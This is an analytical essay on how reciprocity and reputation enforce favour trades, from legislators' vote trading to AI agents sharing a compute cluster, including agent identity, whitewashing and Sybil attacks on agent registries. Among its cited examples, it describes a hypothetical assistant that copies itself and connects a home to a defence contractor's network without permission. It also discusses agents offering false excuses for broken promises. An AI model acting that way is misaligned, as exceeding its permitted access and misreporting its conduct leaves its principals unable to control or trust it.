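The method misses trades on lopsided votes, trades between groups, and favours that members do before a bill reaches the floor, so the true numbers may be much higher. But if the estimates are even roughly right, a typical pair of members exchanges very few favours, and those are years apart. The threat of losing one partner would then be weak, and enforcement would have to come from the rest of the chamber.

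Guerrero and Matter doubt that reputation can enforce vote trades. They point out that each partner can see how the other voted, but neither can complain in public without revealing the deal. This weakens the usual argument that open voting exposes cheats. If Archer promises Boyd that she will vote for the railway and then votes against it, everyone can see her vote, but of her colleagues, only Boyd knows about the promise. He can tell the others privately, but they have to decide whether to believe him.

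These studies provide very little evidence of how often members break promises. Guerrero and Matter count a trade only if both sides delivered, so their data leave out cases where a member took a favour and never returned it. An unreturned favour is also not always a breach. In Hortala-Vallve's repeated-game model, members who would lose from other members' bargains may break up a coalition by supporting someone's bill and asking for nothing. Carrubba and Volden (2000), in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, also model vote trading without outside enforcement. In their model, a coalition lasts only if its members expect to gain more by staying than by deserting once their own bills have passed. This explains how enforcement could work. To show that it does, researchers would have to find members who broke promises and check whether their colleagues stopped trading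 with them, which none of these studies does.

### Trading votes with no reputation at all

Laboratory experiments can record every favour, but many of them make the trades binding. In *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2017), participants transferred their votes to one another before the voting began. Ninety-six per cent of the groups made at least one trade, but nobody could default.

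*Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2010) reports an experiment in which participants could not make promises, talk or sign agreements. The 219 participants sat in committees of three, which voted on three bills one after another. Each bill gave 6 points to one member and took 2 from each of the others, so it could pass only if a member who would lose points voted for it. Participants played 12 times, and the computer reshuffled the committees each time so that nobody could build a reputation.

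Backward induction predicts that self-interested players would reject every bill. But when individual votes were visible, 67 per cent of the members who stood to lose from the first bill voted for it. Support fell to 40 per cent for the second bill, when fewer people could still hope for a reward. When the computer showed only the result of each vote, support among the losers was 35 per cent for the first bill and 22 per cent for the second.

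*Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, a later paper by Fischbacher and Schudy that reuses some of the same sessions, reports how often members returned favours. When votes were visible and the order of the bills was random, the member whose bill came first returned the favour 39 per cent of the time to a supporter whose bill came second, and 25 per cent of the time to one whose bill came third. Across all the sessions with visible votes, members voted for the bill of a colleague who had not supported them only about 3 to 5 per cent of the time, so they were clearly returning favours, but well under half of the time. Since a member loses 2 points by supporting a colleague's bill and gains 6 from a returned vote, giving support is worthwhile if the chance of a returned vote is above a third.

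Reputation could not have caused any of these repayments. Legislators may also keep some of their promises more out of an ordinary habit of returning favours than out of fear of exclusion. Holcombe's explanation leaves out this habit, so it may overstate the effect of reputation.

In some sessions of the experiment, the committee could pass all three bills together as a kind of omnibus bill, which would give each member 2 points more than having no bills. If any member vetoed the package, the committee voted on the bills separately. The package failed 64 per cent of the time when the separate votes would be visible, compared with 48 per cent when they would be secret. Members whose bill would come first had the most to gain from a veto, and with visible votes the share of them who vetoed rose from about 20 per cent in the early games to about 70 per cent in the late ones. Making favours easier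 to trace helped two members to trade but left the third worse off. On average, a veto brought the member whose bill came first 7.5 points instead of the 6 from the package, and left the member whose bill came last with about 2.3.

### Keeping count when excuses are free

Boyd cannot tell whether Archer refused because she could not help or because she did not want to. Exclusion is a poor remedy for this problem. If colleagues accept every excuse, anyone can avoid exclusion by offering one, but if they accept none, they will exclude people who really could not help.

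People can instead keep count of favours rather than judge excuses, as some participants in the experiment by Degan and colleagues seemed to do. The economist Markus Möbius analysed such an arrangement in *Trading Favors* (2001). In his model, two people get opportunities to help each other at random, and only the person who gets an opportunity knows about it. Each helps whenever possible, until the other owes too many favours.

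Suppose that each week there is a one-in-four chance that Archer can help Boyd, the same chance that Boyd can help Archer, and otherwise neither can help. As before, whoever does a favour loses 3 and the other gains 10. They agree that neither may owe more than two favours.

| Week | Who could help | What happens | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boyd | Boyd helps | Archer owes 1 |
| 2 | Neither | Nothing | Archer owes 1 |
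| 3 | Boyd | Boyd helps | Archer owes 2 |
| 4 | Boyd | Boyd declines, because Archer is at the limit | Archer owes 2 |
| 5 | Archer | Archer helps | Archer owes 1 |
| 6 | Archer | Archer pretends that she cannot help | Archer owes 1 |
| 7 | Boyd | Boyd helps | Archer owes 2 |
| 8 | Boyd | Boyd declines, because Archer is at the limit | Archer owes 2 |

In week 6 Archer saves 3 by lying. If she had helped, she would have owed nothing, and Boyd would have helped her in both of the next two weeks. Because she lied, she loses a favour worth 10 in week 8. Boyd never discovers the lie, but he does not need to, because the balance has the same effect whether or not the debtor is honest. He can ignore what she says and look only at what she has done.

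The limit also prevents some useful favours. In week 4 Archer and Boyd together lost a gain of 7, although Archer had done nothing wrong and had only lacked an opportunity to repay. Over a long period, the balance is equally likely to be at any of five values, from Archer owing two to Boyd owing two. At each of the two extremes, half of the opportunities are lost, so the pair loses one opportunity in five overall. In general, if the limit is *L* favours, they lose 1/(2*L* + 1) of the opportunities, which is a third with a limit of one and a ninth with a limit of four.

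They cannot simply set a very high limit, because then an extra favour of credit would be worth too little to be worth earning. The case with a limit of one shows how to work this out. Let *x* be what Archer gains in later favours by clearing a debt of one, and *y* what she gains by getting one ahead when the two are level. In the week after she clears a debt, there is a quarter chance that Boyd can help. He will then do a favour worth 10 that he would otherwise have refused. There is a quarter chance that Archer can help, which would put her one ahead instead of level, a difference of *y*. Otherwise her advantage is still *x*. This gives

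*x* = *g*(10/4 + *y*/4 + *x*/2).

Similarly, being one ahead spares her a favour costing 3 if she is the next who could help, and leaves her level instead of in debt if Boyd is, so

*y* = *g*(3/4 + *x*/4 + *y*/2).

If *g* is 0.9 from one week to the next, *x* is about 5.5 and *y* about 3.5. Both are above 3, so Archer does best to help whenever she can. With a limit of two, the same method shows that a member already one ahead would gain only about 2.1 from doing another favour, so she would pretend she couldn't do it. This pair therefore has to keep to a limit of one and waste a third of its opportunities. If *g* is 0.99, the limit can be as high as four, so patience makes such an arrangement more efficient as well as more stable.

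Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008), in *Trading Favors: Optimal Exchange and Forgiveness*, show that two partners can do better than keeping a simple count of favours if the credit a favour earns depends on the current balance and debts shrink with time. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, also find that letting a debt decline after uneventful periods can improve on a simple count. Forgiveness helps a debtor who has had no chance to repay, but it has to be slow, or she will wait for the debt to disappear.

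A running balance of this kind suits partners who deal with each other often, but not two members of Congress who trade once every four or five years. That may be another reason why legislators rely on committees. A running balance also requires both sides to agree on what counts as a favour.

### Votes that a member would have cast anyway

Suppose Archer votes for the railway in April as she promised, but would have done so anyway because her voters had come to like it. She has kept her word, but Boyd has received nothing in return for the vote he gave her in March.

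The philosopher Toby Ord's paper *Moral Trade* (2015) is about bargains between people with different moral views, such as one person giving up meat if another gives money to fight poverty. Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust that each person needs. "Factual trust" is confidence that the other will do what they agreed, and "counterfactual trust" is confidence that the other would not have done it without the deal. The donor gains nothing if her partner was about to become a vegetarian anyway.

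Boyd's earlier calculation included only factual trust. If *p* is the chance that Archer votes for the railway with the deal, and *u* is the chance that she would have voted for it without the deal, the trade is worth 10(*p* − *u*) − 3 to Boyd. If *p* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.7, he loses 1 on average by trading with Archer, even though she has an excellent record of keeping nine promises out of ten.

Reputation does not help here, because a record of kept promises does not show what a person would otherwise have done. It may even make matters worse, because Archer can build a good name by promising votes she already intends to cast, and she has a reason to pretend to oppose the railway so that she can get something in return for supporting it. A running balance has the same weakness, since a vote that left her no worse off earns as much credit as one that left her worse off by 3.

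Researchers who study roll calls face the problem too. Guerrero and Matter had to estimate how a member would have voted without a deal before they could call a vote a favour, and they needed decades of other votes to do it. Boyd can make a similar estimate by looking up how Archer has voted on other railways.

### An AI agent's excuse

When its data check for the laboratory falls due on Friday, the hospital's agent might report that the hospital told it overnight to work only on admissions, or that the program it uses to read survey files has stopped working. Either could easily be true. The laboratory cannot see the agent's instructions or test its tools, so it knows only that no check has arrived.

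Over many exchanges, the laboratory could learn something from how often the agent makes excuses. If such programs fail in one week out of ten, an agent that reports failures in 8 weeks out of 20 is almost certainly lying, because that many would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 times. But an agent that reports three failures instead of the expected two would not look suspicious, and one that exists for only a few days leaves too short a record to judge.

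Counterfactual trust is also harder to establish than it was for Boyd. The hospital may already run an automatic check on every file it receives, in which case its agent has promised something the laboratory would have got anyway. There is no public record of what the agent does when nobody has asked it for a favour.

Archer's voters change their minds for their own reasons, and she cannot order them to. The hospital, however, can create its agent's excuse by giving it new instructions. It can let the agent make a promise on Monday, collect the 200 hours, and then forbid the agent to deliver. The agent's excuse on Friday would be true, and a laboratory that could read all its instructions would only confirm it.

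The laboratory could avoid the argument by counting the missed check as the hospital's debt, whatever the reason, and refusing to lend more hours until somebody repays it. That would remove the hospital's reason for cancelling the promise, provided the laboratory can tell that the next agent to ask for hours belongs to the hospital.

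## Who owes the debt when agents can be copied, replaced or renamed

In a legislature, it is clear who owes a vote, because a member like Archer has one body, one seat and one name. But when the hospital's agent fails to check the data, the laboratory could count the failure against at least five things: the model's weights, the instance that made the promise, the account that instance used, the developer that trained the model, or the hospital.

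*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and brings in agents built on other companies' models. One of the copies or other agents then connects the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one approved the connection or how many took part.

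What a record should be attached to depends on its purpose. It can help others predict whether an agent will keep its next promise, or it can give somebody a reason to keep it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) draws a similar distinction between reputations that signal skill and reputations that motivate good performance. Attaching the record to the weights is useful for prediction, because two instances with the same weights and similar instructions will probably behave alike. To motivate anyone, the record has to belong to somebody who would lose by being excluded and can influence what the agent does.

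### Four hard cases

Suppose the hospital and an observatory both use the cluster, their agents run on the same model, and the hospital's agent breaks a promise. If the other users blame the model, they will also shut out the observatory, which did nothing wrong. The hospital can escape the blame by switching to another model. Blaming the developer has a similar drawback, since thousands of customers would share one record and each would bear only a small part of the harm from its own broken promises. But it would at least give the developer a reason to train models that keep promises.

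Now suppose the hospital updates its model on Wednesday, between the promise and the due date. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to a digital signature of its current code and model, and checking it whenever the agent does something critical. The laboratory would then know that it is no longer dealing with the same software. But if the debt belonged to that identity, a routine update would cancel it.

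*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances, partly because user accounts do not distinguish between instances run by the same user. If an operator runs fifty agents, such identifiers would help an investigator find out which one went wrong. They are a weak basis for exclusion, however, because the operator can send one of the other 49 to ask for the next favour. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) suggests that an identifier could also link sub-agents to the agent that started them, which would help if the links went all the way back to the operator.

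Finally, an owner may sell an agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a set of public registries for AI agents where this is already possible. Each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. The ratings stay with the token, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation without having earned it. That makes the record a worse guide to future conduct, but the chance to sell may improve the owner's behaviour. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which people who can sell their names when they leave have a reason to behave well until the end, which would ease the problem of the last round. The buyer would also have to take on any favours owed under the name. Otherwise, the seller could accept many favours just before the sale and never return them.

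| Record belongs to | Two copies, one breach | Model updated before the due date | One operator, fifty agents | Agent sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every user of the model suffers | Debt disappears | Operator shares a record with strangers | Debt follows the model |
| Instance | Only the defaulting copy suffers | Debt disappears | Fifty separate records | Debt lasts only as long as the run |
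| Account | Depends on whether the copies share an account | Debt remains | One record or fifty, as the operator chooses | Buyer takes on the debt |
| Developer | Every customer suffers | Debt remains | Operator shares a record with strangers | Debt stays with the developer |
| Principal | Owner of the defaulting copy suffers | Debt remains | One record | Seller still owes the debt |

The principal is the best choice of debtor in most of these cases. The hospital received the 200 hours, can order somebody to do the check, and will want more hours next year.

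Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean tying an AI system's actions to a human principal. They argue that this is necessary but not enough, because agents choose subgoals and make decisions that no human reviews, and a penalty on the principal deters only what the principal can control. They therefore also want "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals that penalties can influence directly.

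Their proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it could act only by presenting a digital certificate. Agents in charge of its money and computing power would be careful about sharing the certificate, because another agent might use it to spend those resources on different goals. If an A-corp owed the laboratory a data check and defaulted, it could lose its own processor time. The proposal depends on agents caring enough about future resources to protect them. The human owners could also abandon an indebted A-corp and start another, so the laboratory would still want to know who they were.

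### What a new name is worth

Whitewashing means dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. The earlier calculation assumed that an excluded agent earns nothing afterwards, but an agent that can whitewash earns whatever a newcomer earns.

Call the value of starting afresh *N*, and suppose for now that the group always detects a breach. A giver that keeps its promise gets −*c* + *gV*, as before. One that breaks it pays nothing this round and starts again in the next, which is worth *gN*. Keeping the promise pays when −*c* + *gV* is at least *gN*, or

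*c* ≤ *g*(*V* − *N*).

If the group treats newcomers as well as established members, *N* equals *V* and the right-hand side is zero. Then no favour with *c* above zero is worth doing, however patient the agent is. For the favour to be worth doing, the group has to make newcomers worse off than established members by at least *c*/*g*.

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *g* = 0.9, that gap must be at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Since *V* is about 11.05, a newcomer's prospects can be worth at most about 9.94. For the impatient agent, with *g* = 0.5, the gap must be at least 2 and *V* is only about 3.33, so a newcomer's prospects must be worth at least 60 per cent less than an established member's.

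One way to create the gap is to require every newcomer to do a favour before receiving one. For the patient agent, such a start is worth −1 + 0.9 × 11.05, or about 8.95, which is 2.1 less than *V* and more than enough. An agent that broke a promise and changed its name would only put off the favour by a round. Friedman and Resnick report a similar custom among online traders of Magic cards, where those without a reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other side would reciprocate.

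The dues have to be higher if some breaches go unpunished. The condition then becomes *c* ≤ *gp*(*V* − *N*), where *p* is the chance that others see a breach, remember it or pass it on, and act on it. If each of those three steps happens 60 per cent of the time, *p* is about 0.22 and the patient agent needs a gap between *V* and *N* of about 5.1, nearly half of *V*. A newcomer would then have to do three favours in a row before receiving any, and somebody would have to check that it did them.

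### Who pays the dues

Friedman and Resnick asked whether a group could avoid burdening newcomers in this way. In their model, random pairs of players play a prisoner's dilemma each round. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. After every round, a fixed share of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of any name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

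If names are permanent, a mild punishment is enough to sustain cooperation. Players refuse to cooperate with anyone who broke the rules in the previous round, then forgive them. Newcomers can expect good treatment from the start. This rule fails if players can change their names at will, because a defector can return as a newcomer and receive the same good treatment.

A more drastic rule would have everyone stop cooperating permanently after a single defection by anybody. Players who never made mistakes could cooperate under that threat, but one accidental keystroke would end all cooperation, and one malicious player could end it deliberately.

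Friedman and Resnick found that cooperation can survive occasional mistakes if newcomers cooperate with established players in good standing, who sometimes defect against them. Each such defection lowers the newcomer's payoff by 2, from 1 to −1, but raises the established player's by only 1, so half of the newcomer's loss benefits no one. They proved that in a large population where mistakes are rare, no other stable arrangement does appreciably better.

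If a share *a* of players leaves each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − *a*/(2 − *a*). The loss is about 5 per cent when one player in ten leaves and about 14 per cent when one in four does. Agents that keep the same name for only a few rounds would lose more than legislators who serve for decades.

Dues also burden honest newcomers. A laboratory that joins the cluster for the first time owes the same dues as a user who has defaulted and changed names. Established members gain from this arrangement, so they may be slow to replace it with something fairer. Dues do encourage a principal to keep using one name, since it would otherwise owe them again for each new agent.

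In the favour game the dues need not be wasteful, because a newcomer loses 1 by doing its first favour and the receiver gains 3. But a newcomer that needs help at once cannot wait until it has done a favour, and two newcomers cannot both go first. If the hospital had joined the cluster that Monday, this rule would have denied it the 200 hours for its forecast.

An entry fee would also discourage name changes, and it would waste nothing if the group shared out the proceeds. But Friedman and Resnick point out that people value money differently. In their example, a fee hurts a rich player only a hundredth as much as a poor one, so a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps the poor out. A large cloud company might be willing to pay for a new name after every default, even at a price that would exclude a small laboratory.

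### One operator praising itself

An operator can invent a good record as well as escape a bad one. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many false identities, for example to praise itself. Suppose the cluster publishes the share of promises that each user is reported to have kept. The observatory has kept four out of five and scores 80 per cent, while an insurer has kept one out of five and scores 20 per cent. The insurer then registers ten more agents, each of which reports that the insurer kept four promises to it. This raises the insurer's record to 41 out of 45, or 91 per cent, which is higher than the observatory's.

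The cluster could admit new agents only if existing members vouch for them. Douceur (2002) showed in *The Sybil Attack* why this may not help. If three members are enough to admit a new identity, an attacker with three accepted identities can use them to admit as many more as it likes.

Douceur also considered tests that one machine should not be able to pass twice, such as solving a computing puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as fifty members. A principal that can pay to run fifty agents can also have them solve fifty puzzles. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, or one machine can pass it repeatedly under different names. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

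Another approach is to accept that false identities will exist and use a scoring rule that they cannot exploit. In 2005, Cheng and Friedman studied which rules have this property. The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman summarises one of their results as showing that any symmetric rule is vulnerable. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are, so swapping their names would swap their scores. The insurer's 91 per cent comes from a symmetric rule, as do the scores of PageRank, the formula that ranks a web page by the links pointing to it.

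More complicated symmetric rules fail too, because an attacker can build a copy of the whole network out of false identities. One of the fakes then has the same position in the copy as the most trusted honest agent has in the original, and a rule that ignores names must give both the same score.

*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* notes that Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric rules are safe. Such a rule can measure trust from the position of the agent deciding whom to trust. Suppose the laboratory knows the observatory well enough to lend it 300 hours on its word, and the observatory would lend the insurer 50. Based on the observatory's opinion, the laboratory should risk at most 50 hours on the insurer. That limit stays the same even if the insurer adds a thousand agents that trust it completely, because none of them has credit with an honest user.

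*AgentValve* (2026) applies the same idea to payments between AI agents. It warns that an agent that relies on a single public score may put any amount of money at risk, because the score doesn't limit the loss.

The drawback is that a stranger with no chain of acquaintances gets no credit, which is again hard on newcomers. The insurer could also earn credit honestly from several users and then default on all of them at once. Seuken and Parkes showed in 2011 that even asymmetric rules cannot prevent some profitable Sybil attacks if they meet three particular requirements, although *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proves that this result does not hold under stricter definitions of what counts as a benefit.

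### Registries and identifiers in 2026

ERC-8004 has been running since 29 January 2026, although *AgentValve* notes that it is still formally a proposed standard. It uses blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Anyone can register an agent in one registry and rate other people's agents in another. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May.

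| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers that look like Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing suspected Sybils | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
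| Median cost of lifting an agent's average above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Ownership can also be misleading, because the account that registers an agent may not operate it. One platform's account received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred almost all of them to separate addresses.

The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but it identifies owners only by account address, so an owner can open another account and praise the agent from there. A reviewer can also enter almost any number. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but one more perfect score would still lift a typical agent above 90.

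Xiong and colleagues classed reviewers as likely Sybils if their accounts had received their first funds from a common source. This doesn't prove a common owner, since unrelated people may get their money from the same service. In the largest groups, reviewers also moved from agent to agent giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated. Because the method could still group unrelated reviewers, the exact percentages are less certain than the findings that ratings cost almost nothing and hardly ever come with evidence.

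Little money was at stake. Among agents on Base whose payments could be matched to them, the median had received $0.70. That is 259 times what it cost to manipulate a score, but Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone lost money by trusting a manipulated score. The registry's designers had warned that unfiltered averages were open to Sybil attacks and expected others to build better scores on top. Those scores would require a system of trusted reviewers, which Xiong and colleagues found did not yet exist. They recommend using medians, asking for evidence of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of each principal instead of each address. For the last of these, the registry would first need a way to tell which addresses belong to the same principal.

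Companies already have better tools for identifying the agents they run themselves. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US government's standards institute, established protocols such as OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE can identify a company's agents and control what they may do. But users often give an agent their own password, and the service then cannot tell the agent from the user. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, tied to the person or system operating it. It considers this harder for consumers' agents, for which work on tying credentials to users is at an early stage.

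Official standards for identifying agents are unfinished. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper published in February, NIST asked how a company should identify its agents and what information an identifier needs. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

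Industry groups are developing their own systems. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes an open framework called Know Your Agent, meant to work across different agent protocols. Chan and colleagues' identifiers for instances are also a proposal. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale.

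A successful identity standard would let the laboratory check that an agent belongs to the hospital and has permission to borrow hours, but not whether the hospital has repaid the last 200 hours it borrowed.

### The case against permanent names

A permanent name reveals a good deal about whoever uses it. Friedman and Resnick mention people with stigmatised illnesses, whistle-blowers and political dissidents, who may need to keep one part of their lives separate from the rest. Similarly, if the hospital's agent used the same identifier everywhere, its trading partners could combine their records and learn which data it was buying and when it was short of staff. Chan and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add that attackers could use identifiers to single out particular agents and their users, and could steal them. A thief could then run up debts in the hospital's name.

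Permanent names also give power to whoever issues them. If Douceur is right that only a central authority can reliably rule out duplicates, that authority can refuse a name to a competitor or withdraw one from a critic. An agent without a name might be unable to trade at all. Wrongful exclusion would also do more harm, because the excluded agent could not start again under a new name.

In response to concerns about privacy, Ford and Strauss argue that accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each receives one online identity that is not linked to their real name. An agent's owner could attend, although the agent itself could not.

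Friedman and Resnick suggest a way to do this without a meeting. An intermediary gives each person only one identifier for a particular setting, and never learns which identifier it is. They explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The hospital writes a new name on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper. It signs the outside with its real name.
2. The intermediary checks the signature and confirms that the hospital has not asked for a name on this cluster before. It then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet.
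3. The hospital opens the returned envelope and shows the signed sheet to the other users, who can see that the name is genuine but not whose it is.

Cryptographers can do the same electronically with a technique called a blind signature. The hospital could not get a second verified name on the cluster, but it could use an unrelated name elsewhere. It should wait before using the new name, because the intermediary might otherwise guess from the timing whose it is.

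This protects privacy, but the intermediary still decides who counts as a separate applicant. That decision is harder for organisations than for people, since a company can set up subsidiaries and apply for a name for each. Using several intermediaries would give each one less power, but a principal could then get a name from each, so the cluster would have to limit how many it recognised.

With permanent names, a group can punish mistakes as mildly as the players in Friedman and Resnick's model do. It can be more lenient with a wrongly accused member if it knows that the member cannot escape punishment by taking a new name.

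The cluster could make permanent names optional. In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, players may use replaceable names, but other players refuse to cooperate with those who do. A milder version would let agents with verified names borrow hours immediately, while other agents would have to do a few favours first.

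## How a breach becomes known and remembered

Even if the hospital keeps one name permanently, the other users of the cluster can exclude it only if they learn that it broke its promise and remember this when it next asks for hours. Under public monitoring, everyone sees whether the hospital's agent checked the data, much as a whole legislature sees a recorded vote. Under private monitoring, only the hospital and the laboratory can know. Gossip is an intermediate case, in which the laboratory tells the others what happened and they have to decide whether to believe the laboratory.

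Exclusion works best under public monitoring, but agents that trade by private message will seldom have it.

### Distrust that spreads by itself

Enforcement can work even under private monitoring, where each member knows only its own experience. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example of a community that sustains cooperation this way. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who is refused refuses everybody from then on. Suppose the hospital refuses the laboratory. The laboratory warns nobody, but it refuses the observatory the next time the observatory needs help. The observatory then refuses the insurer, and eventually somebody refuses the hospital. The hospital loses future favours even though only the laboratory knows what it did.

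Kandori's players act at the same time, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Camera and Gioffré (2022), in *Cooperation in indefinitely repeated helping games*, proved that the same threat can work for favours. In their model a fixed group splits into random pairs each round, and a coin toss determines which member of each pair can help the other. They applied the result to earlier experiments in which the giver of a favour lost 6 points and the receiver gained 12.

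A group of four is small enough to work out by hand. After the hospital refuses the laboratory, two of the four members refuse everyone. Let *W*₂ be the value of the favours a refusing member can still expect at that stage, and *W*₃ the value once three members refuse. The value is zero when all four refuse.

With three refusing, each of them has a one-in-three chance of meeting the last helpful member and a one-in-two chance of being the receiver, so it expects 12/6, or 2 points. The helpful member always meets someone who refuses, and half the time it is the one needing help, in which case it stops helping too. This gives

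*W*₃ = 2 + *gW*₃/2.

With two refusing, each has a two-in-three chance of meeting a helpful member and expects 4 points. The next round starts with two refusing members half the time, three a third of the time and four a sixth of the time, so

*W*₂ = 4 + *g*(*W*₂/2 + *W*₃/3).

If everyone keeps helping, each member gains 3 points a round on average. Doing a favour now is therefore worth −6 + 3*g*/(1 − *g*), and refusing is worth *gW*₂. At *g* = 0.8, helping is worth 6.0 and refusing 6.5, so a member does better by refusing. At *g* = 0.85, helping is worth 11.0 and refusing 7.4, so helping is better. The two are equal when *g* is about 0.81, which agrees with Camera and Gioffré's figure for a group of four.

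| Members | Lowest *g*, private monitoring | Lowest *g*, public monitoring | Rounds until hardly anyone helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 10 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 15 |

Cooperation requires more patience under private monitoring, and more still in larger groups, but the requirement rises slowly with group size. The number of members refusing to cooperate grows almost exponentially at first, so according to Wolitzky, the time refusal takes to reach everyone depends roughly on the logarithm of the group's size.

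### Why one proof rules this out

Zhu and colleagues prove, for nearly the same game, that agents should always refuse under private monitoring. Their proof assumes that no two agents meet twice and that everyone else acts only on public information. The second assumption stops distrust from spreading, because a laboratory that has just been refused still treats the observatory exactly as it would have otherwise. Agents with any memory need not behave that way, and the models in Zhu and colleagues' own experiment received a record of their past dealings.

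Banning repeat meetings would not by itself stop distrust from returning to the hospital, because it could come back through a third member. But a small group with this rule soon runs out of pairs, so the game has a last round and cooperation unravels anyway. In an infinite population the game can continue, but the refusals would almost never reach whoever started them. The conclusion may therefore be right for Zhu and colleagues' game. It does not apply to a few dozen users of one cluster who keep meeting each other, a case closer to Camera and Gioffré's model.

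### Why spreading distrust is fragile

This kind of enforcement punishes everybody for one member's breach, and an accident sets off the same punishment. Suppose each favour has a 1 per cent chance of failing by mistake. A group of four exchanges two favours a round, so its first accident comes after about 50 rounds on average. By the same probabilities as above, it then takes three or four more rounds until nobody helps anyone. A group of 32 exchanges sixteen favours a round, so its first accident comes after about seven rounds on average.

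The threat may also fail because the victim does not want to carry it out. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, describes a player in the prisoner's dilemma who meets a defector in the first round. The player knows that at most one other person has stopped cooperating. Defecting would speed up a collapse that will hurt the player too, so the player may prefer to keep cooperating. Kandori's solution requires that a player lose a great deal by cooperating with a defector, and Pei notes that this loss has to become implausibly large as the group grows. Camera and Gioffré find that, with the payoffs in the favour experiments, a member who has been refused always does better to refuse others, so the problem does not arise there.

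Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made the punishment milder. In one version, everyone sees the same random number each round, and if it is high enough, they all forgive and start again. The chance of an amnesty can make the punishment just severe enough to deter a first breach. A player who has already met a defector then has a reason to defect too, because distrust is already spreading and one more defection does less harm than the first. Ellison showed that this cooperation survives small amounts of noise.

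Wolitzky describes a result he obtained with Sugaya for groups in which players cannot recognise each other. If each member has some fixed chance, however small, of being one that always defects, then a large enough group will have almost no cooperation in any equilibrium, no matter how patient the other members are. Among AI agents, a faulty program or a principal who forbids all favours would produce such a member.

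Recognising partners helps only if each pair meets often. A user that meets one other user a day learns one fact a day, so it would need years to form an opinion of everyone in a cluster of a thousand. Wolitzky and Sugaya found that cooperation becomes possible again if partners can talk before they act, because each can pass on what it thinks of all the others.

People do not seem to punish in Kandori's way. Camera and Gioffré looked at an experiment with groups of four, private monitoring and a 93 per cent chance of another round. Only 51 per cent of givers helped in the first round, so there was a refusal in most groups immediately. If players had punished as Kandori describes, help should have vanished by about the tenth round, but the rate of helping averaged 46 per cent over the first 13 rounds and 38 per cent afterwards. About 27 per cent of players helped at every opportunity and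 30 per cent never did, which suggests that many people kept helping despite refusals.

### Whether the victim tells the truth

Gossip would let the group punish the hospital alone, but only if the laboratory is willing to report the breach. It may not be, because a reporter usually gains nothing directly. In Zhu and colleagues' proof that gossip can sustain cooperation, honest reporting is an equilibrium only because a report, true or false, doesn't affect the reporter's own payoff.

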